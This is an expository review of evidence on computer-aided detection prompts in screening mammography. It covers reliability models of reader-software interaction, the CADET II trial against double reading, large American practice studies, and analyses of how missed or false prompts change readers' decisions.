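Strigini and colleagues give other reasons for not relying on the parallel model. Readers do not search and judge in separate steps, so an investigator cannot record what they have noticed but not yet judged. They may also judge a feature differently when the software has marked it. If they search less carefully because they expect prompts, data from readers who work alone will give the wrong value for Hmiss.

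### A model that allows the prompts to influence the reader

Their second model avoids these problems by making no assumption about how the reader works. Strigini and colleagues call it sequential, because the software processes the mammogram first and the reader then decides with its output in front of her. The name can cause confusion, since the FDA uses "sequential" for the opposite order, in which the reader goes first. The formula is

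P(Hf) = P(Hf | Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf | Mf) × P(Mf)

Hf means that the human fails to recall a woman with cancer, Ms that the machine succeeds in marking the cancer, and Mf that it fails to mark it. The vertical bar means "given that". The reader has one miss rate for cancers that the machine marks and another for cancers that it does not, and the formula weights each rate by the proportion of cancers it applies to. Changing these two rates can represent any influence of the machine on the reader, helpful or harmful.

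Some cancers are harder to detect than others, so Strigini and colleagues apply the formula separately to each class of cancer and then average the results, weighted by how common each class is. They illustrate this with invented numbers that they consider realistic in size but that do not describe any particular product.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
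| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the software is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the software is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

With the software, the reader misses 0.93 × 14% + 0.07 × 18% = 14.3% of easy cancers and 0.59 × 40% + 0.41 × 90% = 60.5% of difficult ones. Since 90% of cancers are easy, the reader misses 0.9 × 14.3% + 0.1 × 60.5% = 18.9% of all cancers.

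Suppose the manufacturer can cut the software's misses to a tenth, but only for one class of cancer. The easy cancers look like the better choice because they are nine times as common. The next table shows the results of both choices and of a program that never misses.

| | Missed by the software | Missed by the reader with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
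| Improved on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Software that never misses | 0% | 16.6% |

Improving the software on easy cancers would raise its sensitivity to about 95%, compared with 93% if it were improved on difficult cancers, but would hardly help the reader. A programme that chose between the two versions by their advertised sensitivity would therefore pick the version that helps the reader less. Out of 10,000 women with cancer, the version improved on easy cancers would mark the cancers of 567 more women than the unimproved software, but the reader would recall only about 23 more. The version improved on difficult cancers would mark the cancers of 369 more, and the reader would recall about 185 more.

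The difference comes from how strongly the reader's success depends on the software's. Strigini and colleagues measure this with an index, t, which is the reader's miss rate when the software is wrong minus her miss rate when it is right:

t = P(Hf | Mf) − P(Hf | Ms)

In the example, t is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones. Within each class, the reader's overall miss rate is P(Hf | Ms) + P(Mf) × t. Better software lowers the second term, and the benefit is large only where t is large. The first term would remain even if the software never missed a cancer, and the reader in the example would still miss 16.6%. Only a change in how she reads or responds to prompts could lower that figure.

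Software misses add 2.3 points to the 16.6% floor, more than the averages alone would predict. The software misses 10.4% of cancers on average and the average t is 8.6 points, and the product of the two is only 0.9 points. The other 1.4 points are again a covariance, this time between the software's miss rate and t. They arise because the software fails most often on the difficult cancers, where the reader depends on it most.

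### Using the model to predict results in practice

The model can also help translate an experiment's results into a forecast for a screening programme. In the invented example, difficult cancers make up 20% of cancers in the experiment but only 10% in ordinary screening, and the reader and the software miss 23.5% of the cancers in the experiment. Reweighting the two classes to match ordinary screening gives an expected miss rate of 18.9%. This works only if the readers' miss rates within each class stay the same outside the experiment. The comparison by Evans and colleagues suggested that readers may miss more cancers when cancer is as rare as it is in real screening.

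The miss rates could also change over time. Strigini and colleagues mention that readers might grow complacent as they get used to the software, or become better at spotting its failures. A large improvement in the software could make readers less careful. They think a small improvement is less likely to change readers' behaviour, because software misses are too rare for a reader to notice the difference. At the English cancer rate, software that missed 10% of cancers would miss one cancer in about 800 examinations.

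The index t does not show whether the software helps. If readers distrusted and ignored every prompt, t would be zero, but the prompts could still distract them and raise their miss rate above what it would be without CAD. Judging the benefit requires the miss rate of readers working without the software, which the sequential formula does not include. The 18.9% miss rate in the example would be better than that of readers alone if they missed 21%, but worse if they missed 17%.

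A high t also does not prove that the software influences the reader. Strigini and colleagues warn that, within a class of cancers, some may be easy for both the software and the reader and others hard for both. The reader will then do worse, on average, on the cancers the software misses, even if she ignores the prompts.

The readings without CAD in the British trial show how large this effect can be. Of the readers' 741 errors, 427 were on the roughly 16 cancers that the software had missed. The 50 readers made about 800 decisions on these cancers, so they missed them about 53% of the time, compared with about 14% for the cancers that the software had marked. Treating all 60 cancers as one class would give a t of about 39 points, even though these readers saw no prompts and the software could not have influenced their decisions.

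## Single reading with prompts compared with double reading

Before a European programme replaces its second reader with software, it needs to know whether one reader with prompts finds as many cancers as two readers. American radiologists mostly read alone, so the relevant comparison for them is a single reader with and without prompts. Investigators have studied both comparisons since the early 2000s, with conflicting results.

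### The first comparisons

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports an early experiment in which 19 radiologists read old screening mammograms from 120 women. The women had all received a normal result, but 31 later developed an interval cancer. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with prompts, compared with 32.2% without. They also recalled women without cancer more often with prompts, in 23.9% of readings compared with 16.9%. Seven extra false alarms for every 100 healthy women would nearly triple the recall rate in a programme that recalls 4% of women, although radiologists in an experiment have less reason to limit recalls.

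Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson (2005) found a much smaller gain in ordinary screening, in a study of 6,111 women in the British programme. Prompts raised a single reader's sensitivity by 1.3%, while a second reader raised it by 8.2%. At the usual English rate, screening would find about 55 cancers in a group of this size, so the two gains differ by about four cancers.

Researchers from Aberdeen and Manchester found the opposite a year later. Eight radiologists used ImageChecker to re-read more than 10,000 mammograms that had already been double read, according to Health Imaging's *Study: CAD more effective than double reading images*. Health Imaging reports both that single reading with prompts found 6.5% more cancers and that it increased the detection rate by 15%. Both figures can be right if the first is in percentage points, in which case double reading found about 43% of the cancers and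 single reading with prompts about 50%. Sensitivities this low suggest that the researchers also counted many cancers diagnosed after the original screening. The re-readings could not affect the women's care, so the radiologists may have been more willing to recall women than they would have been in a clinic.

### CADET II

The strongest evidence for prompts comes from CADET II, the trial mentioned earlier, which Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led at three English screening centres. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the results. The trial enrolled 31,057 women. The investigators randomly assigned each batch of films to double reading, single reading with prompts, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28 (Gilbert, 2008, *CADET 2 results/computer-aided detection update*).

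The main comparison came from the large third group. Single reading with prompts and double reading covered the same women in this group, so differences between women could not favour either method. The two small groups had 12 and 8 cancers, too few to compare.

According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008), the readers were 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight radiographers, and used a later version of ImageChecker. NEJM Journal Watch (2008) reports that when the two readers in double reading disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers settled the case. The table gives the results for the 28,204 women whose mammograms the investigators could evaluate under both arrangements.

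| | Double reading | One reader with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

Single reading with prompts found one fewer cancer than double reading and recalled about 150 more women. The extra recalls may have come from the lack of arbitration as much as from the prompts. In the English records described earlier, centres recalled fewer women after the second reading and arbitration than the first readers had wanted to. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that programmes using CAD should also arbitrate, to keep recall rates low. Having a second person review every recall would mean checking about 39 examinations per 1,000, far less work than a full second reading. However, the arbitrators would probably also dismiss some of the 198 cancers.

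The difference of one cancer also has a wide margin of error. Its 95% confidence interval, which takes into account how many cancers only one of the arrangements found, runs from about 16 fewer cancers with prompts to about 14 more.

None of the three groups in CADET II had a single reader without prompts, so the trial did not measure what the prompts added. Other studies allow a rough estimate. If a second reader raises detection by 10%, a single reader without prompts would have found about 181 of the cancers, 18 fewer than double reading. That difference is just outside the confidence interval. The prompts therefore probably helped, but the results do not rule out that they provided only a small part of what a second reader adds.

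### Which cancers each arrangement found

In CADET II, double reading found 199 cancers and single reading with prompts found 198, but they were not all the same cancers. The two arrangements together found 227, so 170 of them were found by both (199 + 198 − 227). Double reading found 29 that single reading with prompts missed, and single reading with prompts found 28 that double reading missed.

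A follow-up led by Jonathan James, *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading*, confirms the figure of 170. Experienced radiologists reviewed the original films and recorded the main sign of each cancer and whether the software had marked it correctly. Yee (2010) gives the full breakdown in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*.

| Main sign of cancer | Found by both | Found only by double reading | Found only by one reader with prompts | Share the software marked correctly |
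|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 116 | 13 | 16 | 87% |
| Microcalcifications | 41 | 6 | 7 | 100% |
| Parenchymal deformity | 6 | 7 | 1 | 50% |
| Asymmetric density | 2 | 1 | 3 | 80% |
| Unknown | 5 | 2 | 1 | |
| All | 170 | 29 | 28 | |

Double reading found 13 of the 14 cancers that appeared as parenchymal deformities, places where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape without a central mass. The reader with prompts found only 7. The software searched for a dense centre, which these cancers lack, and marked only half of them. The reader with prompts found five of the six cancers that appeared as asymmetric densities, patches that look denser than the same area in the other breast, while double reading found three.

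These numbers are small. If each arrangement were equally likely to find a deformity that the other missed, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would happen about 7% of the time. The pattern is more believable because the software also detected deformities poorly. The cancers found only by double reading also tended to be in women with denser breasts.

James's team had expected the prompts to help most with microcalcifications, because CAD is good at marking them, but the two arrangements found almost the same number of cancers of this type. Only double reading found six of them. The reader with prompts did not recall these women, though she presumably had a correct prompt for each cancer, because the software marked all the microcalcifications. She may have judged them harmless or ignored the prompts because so many are false. Better marking would not have helped in either case, but a second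 reader might have judged the microcalcifications differently.

Some of the difference between the arrangements is unrelated to the software. In CADET II, 57 of the 227 cancers (25%) were found by only one arrangement. In the Copenhagen records, two radiologists reading without prompts differed even more often. Of the 434 cancers flagged by at least one of them, 133 (31%) were flagged by only one. If CADET II had compared two pairs of readers, both double reading without prompts, the lists of cancers would also have differed.

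The tumours that only double reading found did not differ significantly in type, size, grade or spread to the lymph nodes from those that only single reading with prompts found, so the pathology results give no reason to prefer either method.

### Why equal sensitivity does not show independence

Two arrangements can have the same sensitivity whether they miss the same cancers or completely different ones. In the next table, 100 women have cancer and each arrangement finds 80 of the cancers.

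| | Found by both | Found only by the first | Found only by the second | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They miss the same cancers | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Their misses are independent | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| They never miss the same cancer | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Both arrangements have a sensitivity of 80% in every row, but the number of cancers that both miss ranges from 0 to 20. The published CADET II figures do not include this number, so an investigator cannot use them to tell the rows apart.

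In CADET II, both arrangements found 170 cancers, double reading alone found 29, and single reading with prompts alone found 28. These figures are compatible with different numbers of cancers missed by both. If the misses were independent, that number would be 29 × 28 / 170, or about 5. The English programme has about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women over three years, which would mean about 85 among the 28,204 women in the trial. Both arrangements would have missed all of these, because a cancer flagged by either and confirmed at assessment would have been detected at screening. With 85 shared misses, the two sensitivities would be about 64%, still almost equal. The reader with prompts would have missed 15% of the cancers that double reading found and 75% of those that double reading missed.

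Such a strong overlap would not be surprising, since most interval cancers show no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. Gilbert's team correctly noted that the interval cancers would lower both sensitivities without changing the difference between them. Complete follow-up would therefore improve the estimate of each sensitivity without affecting the trial's main conclusion.

Even a complete count would show only how far the pair's misses overlap with those of the reader who used prompts. It would not show how far that reader's own misses overlap with the software's, or whether the software influenced her. A reader who found every cancer the software marked and a third of the rest could have the same total as one who ignored the software. A programme could not tell from the total whether it depended on the software or was paying for software that had no effect.

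### CAD in American practice

American facilities were already using prompts in routine work while British researchers were comparing them with a second reader. Joshua Fenton's team at the University of California, Davis, published the first large assessment in 2007. According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, it covered 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002 and included more than 222,000 women, 2,351 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven facilities introduced CAD during the study, and their results before and after were as follows.

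| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Share of those that were ductal carcinoma in situ | 28% | 37% |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were too large to be due to chance. The increase in sensitivity could have been due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read at these facilities after CAD arrived. The true sensitivity with CAD could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 89%. Fenton's team estimated that measuring the effect on sensitivity reliably would take about 750,000 mammograms. Based on their figures, CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found, counting ductal carcinoma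 in situ as cancer.

The area under the ROC curve combines sensitivity and specificity into one measure of accuracy. It is the probability that readers rate a mammogram showing cancer as more suspicious than one without cancer. Across all 43 facilities, it was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it.

The facilities that adopted CAD started with a lower recall rate than the rest, 10.1% compared with 11.2%, so their rate might have risen somewhat towards the average anyway, but it rose well past that of the other facilities. Something other than CAD might have changed at the same time, though the patients and radiologists stayed much the same.

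### The defence of CAD

In an editorial published with the study, Ferris Hall called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. He did not think they settled the matter, and said it took two to three decades of controversy to prove that screening mammography itself saves lives.

Users of CAD had more specific reasons to doubt the 2007 study. The facilities had used the software for an average of only 18 months, so their radiologists may still have been learning when to dismiss a prompt. The manufacturer had also updated the software since 2002. Fenton's team found similar results after excluding each facility's first three months with CAD, which only partly addresses the concern about inexperience.

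Matthew Gromet, who headed breast imaging at a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, offered contrary evidence. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) describes his study of 231,221 mammograms, which compared single reading without CAD, single reading with CAD, and double reading. Single reading with CAD was the most sensitive of the three, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008). Its recall rate was higher than that of single reading alone but lower than that of double reading.

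This would be an even better result for CAD than CADET II's. However, the practice used each arrangement on a different group of women at a different time, so any change in the women, the equipment or the radiologists' habits could have affected the results. CADET II is the better test of whether prompts can replace a second reader because it used both arrangements on the same women during the same period.

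Some American studies that favoured CAD used another design, in which a radiologist recorded a decision, looked at the prompts straight away, and then recorded a second decision. This removes the differences between women, but it can also exaggerate the benefit. A radiologist who knows that prompts are coming may search less carefully the first time. The cancers she then finds because of the prompts count as a gain, even if she would have found them without the software.

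### Larger American studies

In *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. CAD was again associated with lower specificity, and a smaller share of recalled women had cancer. AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (2011) reports that sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same with and without CAD. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, invasive tumours were also no smaller or less advanced with CAD. If prompts had helped radiologists catch cancers earlier, the tumours should have been smaller on average.

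The study was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit, but it still covered only film. Digital mammography was replacing film by then, and the software could work directly on digital images instead of on scanned films.

Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues studied digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. The data covered 323,973 women and 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, according to AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*. Of these radiologists, 82 never used CAD, 82 always used it and 107 sometimes did. The researchers could compare how radiologists in the last group performed with and without the software.

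| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists: mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| All radiologists: sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| All radiologists: specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| All radiologists: cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| The 107 who did both: mammograms | 337,572 | 45,990 |
| The 107 who did both: sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| The 107 who did both: specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

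Across all radiologists, CAD made no clear difference to sensitivity, specificity or the overall detection rate. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9), but not more invasive cancer. Interval cancers were slightly more common with CAD (0.76 per 1,000 compared with 0.62), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The results hardly changed when Lehman's team left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so a lack of practice does not explain them. Lehman's team also saw no sign of the large rise in false alarms that Fenton's team found in 2007.

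Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was about six percentage points lower with CAD. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD as without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists who used CAD and those who did not. The result is consistent with the idea that readers search less carefully when they expect prompts.

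This is still weak evidence of harm. The upper end of the confidence interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no difference. The 45,990 mammograms these radiologists read without CAD probably included only about 225 from women with cancer, so the six-point difference corresponds to about 14 cancers. The radiologists generally worked with CAD at some sites and without it at others, and the sites may have differed in ways the adjustment did not account for. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. Lehman's team advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

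In a 2015 commentary summarised by Claire Pillar for HealthManagement, Fenton gave another possible reason for the lack of benefit. He wrote that digital images might have improved radiologists' reading so much that any small effect of CAD was no longer detectable. If so, CAD might once have been useful, but that would not justify paying for it with digital mammography.

### Why the results differ

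Systematic reviews did not resolve the conflict. In 2008, Taylor and Potts pooled ten studies that compared reading with and without CAD. CAD significantly increased the recall rate but did not significantly improve cancer detection. Azavedo and colleagues looked for studies that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. They excluded 996 of the 1,049 abstracts they screened and concluded that the remaining evidence was insufficient to show whether CAD was as good as a second reader.

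The British and American studies addressed different questions, but that alone does not explain why their results differ. If CAD adds nothing to a single reader, as the larger American studies suggest, and a second reader adds 10%, then single reading with prompts in CADET II should have found about 18 fewer cancers than double reading, but it found only one fewer. Either prompts worked better in CADET II than in American practice, or double reading added less than usual, or chance favoured single reading.

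Chance may be part of the explanation. If prompts had added only the 1.3% that Khoo and colleagues measured, the single reader in CADET II would have found about 183 cancers, at the lower end of the confidence interval.

How readers used the software probably also mattered. Readers in CADET II knew that investigators were comparing their decisions with those of a pair of colleagues, so they had reason to take each prompt seriously. In American practice, a mammogram could count as read with CAD even if the radiologist barely looked at the prompts. Fenton's team in 2007 knew only whether a facility had the software, not whether a radiologist had used it for a particular woman. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, point out that many studies measured CAD's accuracy but few examined how clinics put it into practice.

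Insurance payments gave American facilities a reason to use CAD whether or not it helped. In 2001, less than 5% of screening mammograms in the United States used CAD. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 CAD was used on 74% of its patients' screening mammograms. According to Lehman, Medicare was paying about $7 per examination in 2015 and many private insurers were paying more than $20. If some facilities bought the software mainly for this income, their radiologists may have had little training in it and little interest in the prompts. None of the studies measured this directly.

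American radiologists reading without CAD also recalled more women, about 9 to 10%, compared with 3.4% under double reading in CADET II. Readers who recall more women have probably already recalled many of those whose cancers a prompt might point out, so CAD can add less. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the two screening systems were so different that the implications of CADET II for American practice were unclear.

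Confounding could have affected the American results in either direction. Women and facilities with CAD differed from those without, and statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences researchers recorded. In Lehman's data, 83% of the mammograms read with CAD were from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. CADET II avoids this problem through its paired design, so it is better evidence of what prompts can do for English readers in a trial. The American studies better show what happened when a whole health system bought the software and left radiologists to use it as they liked.

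### What became of this software

CAD spread furthest in the United States, even as the evidence against it accumulated. By 2015, it was used on more than 90% of American mammograms, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Lehman's team estimated that it cost over $400 million a year. Lehman told AuntMinnie that "CAD is a story of getting ahead of ourselves". Fenton called on Medicare and other payers to stop paying for it.

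The English screening programme kept double reading even after CADET II. Gilbert's team had presented the choice as a question of cost, with programmes weighing the readers' time saved against the price of the software and the additional recalls.

Manufacturers have since moved from hand-designed features to deep learning. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes how early enthusiasm for CAD gave way to the view that it does little or nothing to improve radiologists' performance.

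## Cancers the software did not prompt

A reader's overall sensitivity can stay the same even if prompts help her find some cancers and make her miss others. The most detailed evidence on cancers the software leaves unmarked comes from the British trial for the Health Technology Assessment programme and the studies that followed from it.

### A trial with no average effect

In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) had 50 readers read every mammogram with and without prompts, at least a week apart and in random order. They found that the prompts had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity.

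The team then tried a set of mammograms chosen to favour the software. It contained 44 cancers that a reader had once missed, and the investigators gave preference to those the software had marked. With prompts, the sensitivity of 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, and their specificity from 86% to 87%. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 6.4, so the prompts may have helped a little, but a three-point gain is small for a test that favoured the software. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the software placed too many false prompts and missed too many subtle cancers, and that readers might need longer to get used to it.

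An average effect near zero could mean that readers ignored the prompts. To check this, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, reexamined the individual decisions of the 50 readers. The table shows how many times a reader was right about a mammogram in one reading and wrong in the other.

| | Right only with prompts | Right only without prompts |
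|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked correctly | 147 | 113 |
| Cancers the software missed | 73 | 89 |
| Normal mammograms with false prompts | 443 | 495 |
| Normal mammograms without prompts | 103 | 42 |

Readers changed their decision in 422 of 2,988 pairs of cancer readings, or 14%. Much of this is probably ordinary inconsistency, since the changes went in both directions. In every row, however, more changes went towards the software's output than against it, so readers did better when the output was right and worse when it was wrong.

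The effect is clearest on normal mammograms without prompts. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these when they read without the software and 9.7% when they saw that it had marked nothing, because the lack of prompts rightly reassured them.

The evidence of harm is weaker for cancers that the software missed. The difference between 89 and 73 is only 16 decisions out of nearly 750, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The contrast between missed and marked cancers is more convincing (p = 0.03), but that test treats every decision as independent, even though all 50 readers judged the same 15 missed cancers. When the team compared cancers instead of decisions, the result was only just significant (p = 0.045).

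### Readers tested on the software's misses

Fifteen missed cancers were too few to show how readers respond when the software fails. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 women's mammograms from the manufacturer's collection. Thirty of the women had cancer. The software had marked the cancer correctly in 10 of these cases, placed prompts only in the wrong area in 11, and placed no prompts in the other nine.

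Twenty readers who had taken part in the earlier trial read this set with prompts. The team did not tell them that the software would miss two-thirds of the cancers instead of about a quarter. To keep readers from noticing, the team made the set the same size as the earlier ones and included nearly as many correctly marked cancers.

The disguise seems to have worked on at least some readers. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five thought its prompts had been more useful this time because fewer were distracting.

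The team initially planned no comparison group because they only wanted to estimate the reader's miss rate when the software fails, one of the terms in their sequential model. But the 20 readers recalled just 52% of the cancers, so low that the team recruited 19 others to read the same mammograms without prompts. The second group recalled 68%.

| | Cancers | Recalled with prompts | Recalled without prompts | Difference in points |
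|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Prompts only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| No prompts | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| All software misses | 20 | 39% | 57% | −18 |

As in the earlier trial, the cancers the software missed were also harder for readers to detect without prompts. These readers' recall was 33 percentage points lower for those cancers than for the ones the software marked. Among readers who saw the prompts, the gap was 42 points.

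### How much of the fall came from missing prompts

The missing prompts probably do not explain the whole 18-point fall, because the readers with prompts also recalled 9 points fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly. If the same 9-point difference between the two groups of readers applies to the cancers the software missed, about 9 of the 18 points are specific to those cancers.

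This remainder is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 19 points even if every decision were independent. The true interval is wider because all the decisions come from the same few readers and cancers.

Some of the cancers may also have been invisible. Six experienced readers looked at the mammograms again after learning where each cancer was. Based on their comments, the team classed six cancers, all missed by the software, as probably undetectable. Excluding these six, the readers' overall sensitivity was 61% with prompts and 73% without, still a significant difference. For the remaining 14 software misses, sensitivity was 47% with prompts and 62% without. The fall is then 15 points instead of 18, and about 6 of those 15 points are specific to software misses.

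The lack of random assignment is a more serious flaw, because the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. The team recruited the second group only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. This difference probably does not explain the result, because radiologists and radiographers had similar sensitivity in the earlier trial.

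The readers with prompts may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. They also recalled fewer women without cancer (their specificity was 90%, compared with 86% without prompts), although this difference was not significant. Such reluctance would lower recall only slightly for cancers that almost every reader recalls, but much more for cancers on which readers disagree.

Comparing odds instead of percentage points allows for this. The odds of recall are the number of recalls for each decision not to recall. For correctly marked cancers, they were 9 to 1 without prompts and 4.3 to 1 with them. For software misses, they were 1.33 to 1 and 0.63 to 1. Both drops are 53%, so by this measure the drop was no larger for software misses as a whole than for correctly marked cancers. The odds dropped more, by 69%, for cancers on mammograms where the software placed no prompts at all, but this figure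 falls to 58% when the six probably invisible cancers are excluded.

A general reluctance to recall, and little else, could therefore explain the experiment's results. The software may have caused that reluctance, or the two groups may have differed anyway. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because no reader read the set both with and without the software.

The 50-reader trial avoids the problem, because each reader served as her own comparison.

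| | Missed without prompts | Missed with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked correctly | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancers the software missed | 57.1% | 59.4% |

Readers missed 1.6 percentage points fewer of the cancers the software marked and 2.3 points more of those it didn't, a difference of about 4 points. This is probably a better estimate of the software's influence under those conditions than the 9 points from the second experiment, though it is based on only 15 cancers the software missed.

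Even the larger estimate would mean few extra missed cancers in a screening programme. Suppose that 120 of 10,000 women have cancer and that the software fails to mark a quarter of the cancers, or 30. If the reader's miss rate for those 30 rose by 2.3 percentage points, she would miss 0.7 more cancers on average, and if it rose by 9 points, she would miss 2.7 more. If her detection rate for the 90 marked cancers also rose by 1.6 points, she would find 1.4 more of them. The net effect could be a small gain or a small loss, which is consistent with the trial's average of about zero.

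It is uncertain how far any of these figures apply to routine screening. In the earlier trial, the mammograms without prompts in each set of 60 included 6 to 11 normal ones and only one or two with cancer, so readers had good reason to treat a mammogram without prompts as probably normal. In the new set, nine of the 27 mammograms without prompts showed cancer, so this habit failed unusually often. It would fail much less often in real screening, but readers would also have more time to form it.

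### Changes on individual features

A recall decision does not show whether the reader saw the cancer, because a reader may recall a woman with cancer for a harmless shadow elsewhere in the breast. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) therefore compared the true position of the cancer with the suspicious features that the 50 readers had marked on their forms.

The analysis focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. In about 13.5% of the recalls of these women, the reader had not picked out the cancer as the most suspicious feature. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without. An assessment clinic might still find the cancer in some of these women, but the reader had not detected it. Ordinary sensitivity figures count these recalls as successes.

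This may explain an odd result in the 2004 experiment. All 20 readers with prompts failed to recall the same two cancers, while six readers without prompts recalled one and four recalled the other. Experienced reviewers thought hardly anyone would be able to detect either cancer, so some of those recalls were probably lucky.

The 45 women had 82 cancerous features in total, because a cancer can appear in more than one view or place. The software correctly marked 48 of these features. The table shows how the readers' responses changed when they could see the prompts.

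| | Reader marked the feature at all | Reader judged it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous features with a correct prompt | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Cancerous features without a correct prompt | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| All cancerous features | −1.0 points (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) |

The losses on unprompted features are larger than the gains on prompted ones, and both are statistically significant. This is the best evidence that missing prompts influence readers, because it compares the same readers on the same features and excludes recalls made for the wrong reason. The average effect was close to zero because more features had correct prompts than lacked them, so the smaller gains offset the larger losses.

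False prompts influenced readers too. In a separate count of everything the software had marked, a prompt made readers 2.8 points more likely to judge a cancerous feature suspicious and 4.9 points more likely to judge a harmless one suspicious. The readers were paying attention to the software, but they often could not tell its correct prompts from its false ones.

The analysis is limited because a single radiologist decided where each cancer was and the readers had little experience with CAD. Alberdi and colleagues call their results preliminary.

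### Which readers gained and which lost

The 50-reader trial also suggests that prompts help some readers and hinder others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. This share was zero for 18 of the 60 cancers. They measured each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also without prompts. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, on a scale where recalling women at random scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1.

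The team then fitted two statistical models, one to the readings with prompts and one to those without, to predict from a cancer's difficulty and a reader's ability whether the reader would recall the woman. The difference between the two models' predictions was the estimated effect of the software. A plot of these differences suggested separating the six most able readers from the other 44, and the 45 easy cancers from the 15 difficult ones.

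With prompts, the 44 readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most able readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). The loss is larger in percentage points but involves fewer decisions, about 13 compared with about 32 for the gain, because the six readers made only 89 usable decisions about difficult cancers without prompts.

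The team chose the groupings after seeing where the differences lay, so the confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. A new sample of readers and cancers might show a smaller effect or none.

The six readers were chosen because they did well without prompts, and some of that success was probably luck, so they would tend to do worse in their other readings even if the prompts had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect on the result, because ability and sensitivity were only weakly correlated. But the six found 40% of the difficult cancers without prompts, compared with 29% for the other readers, and about 26% with prompts. If they had merely fallen to the other readers' 29%, that would account for most of the drop.

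The 2008 analysis of individual features reduces this problem by measuring readers' ability across both readings. It again found that prompts helped the less able readers and hindered the top 10 to 20%. The top readers did worse on cancerous features that the software had marked correctly, so missing prompts cannot have caused this loss. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that able readers may find prompts distracting or learn to distrust a marginal feature because the software has marked it.

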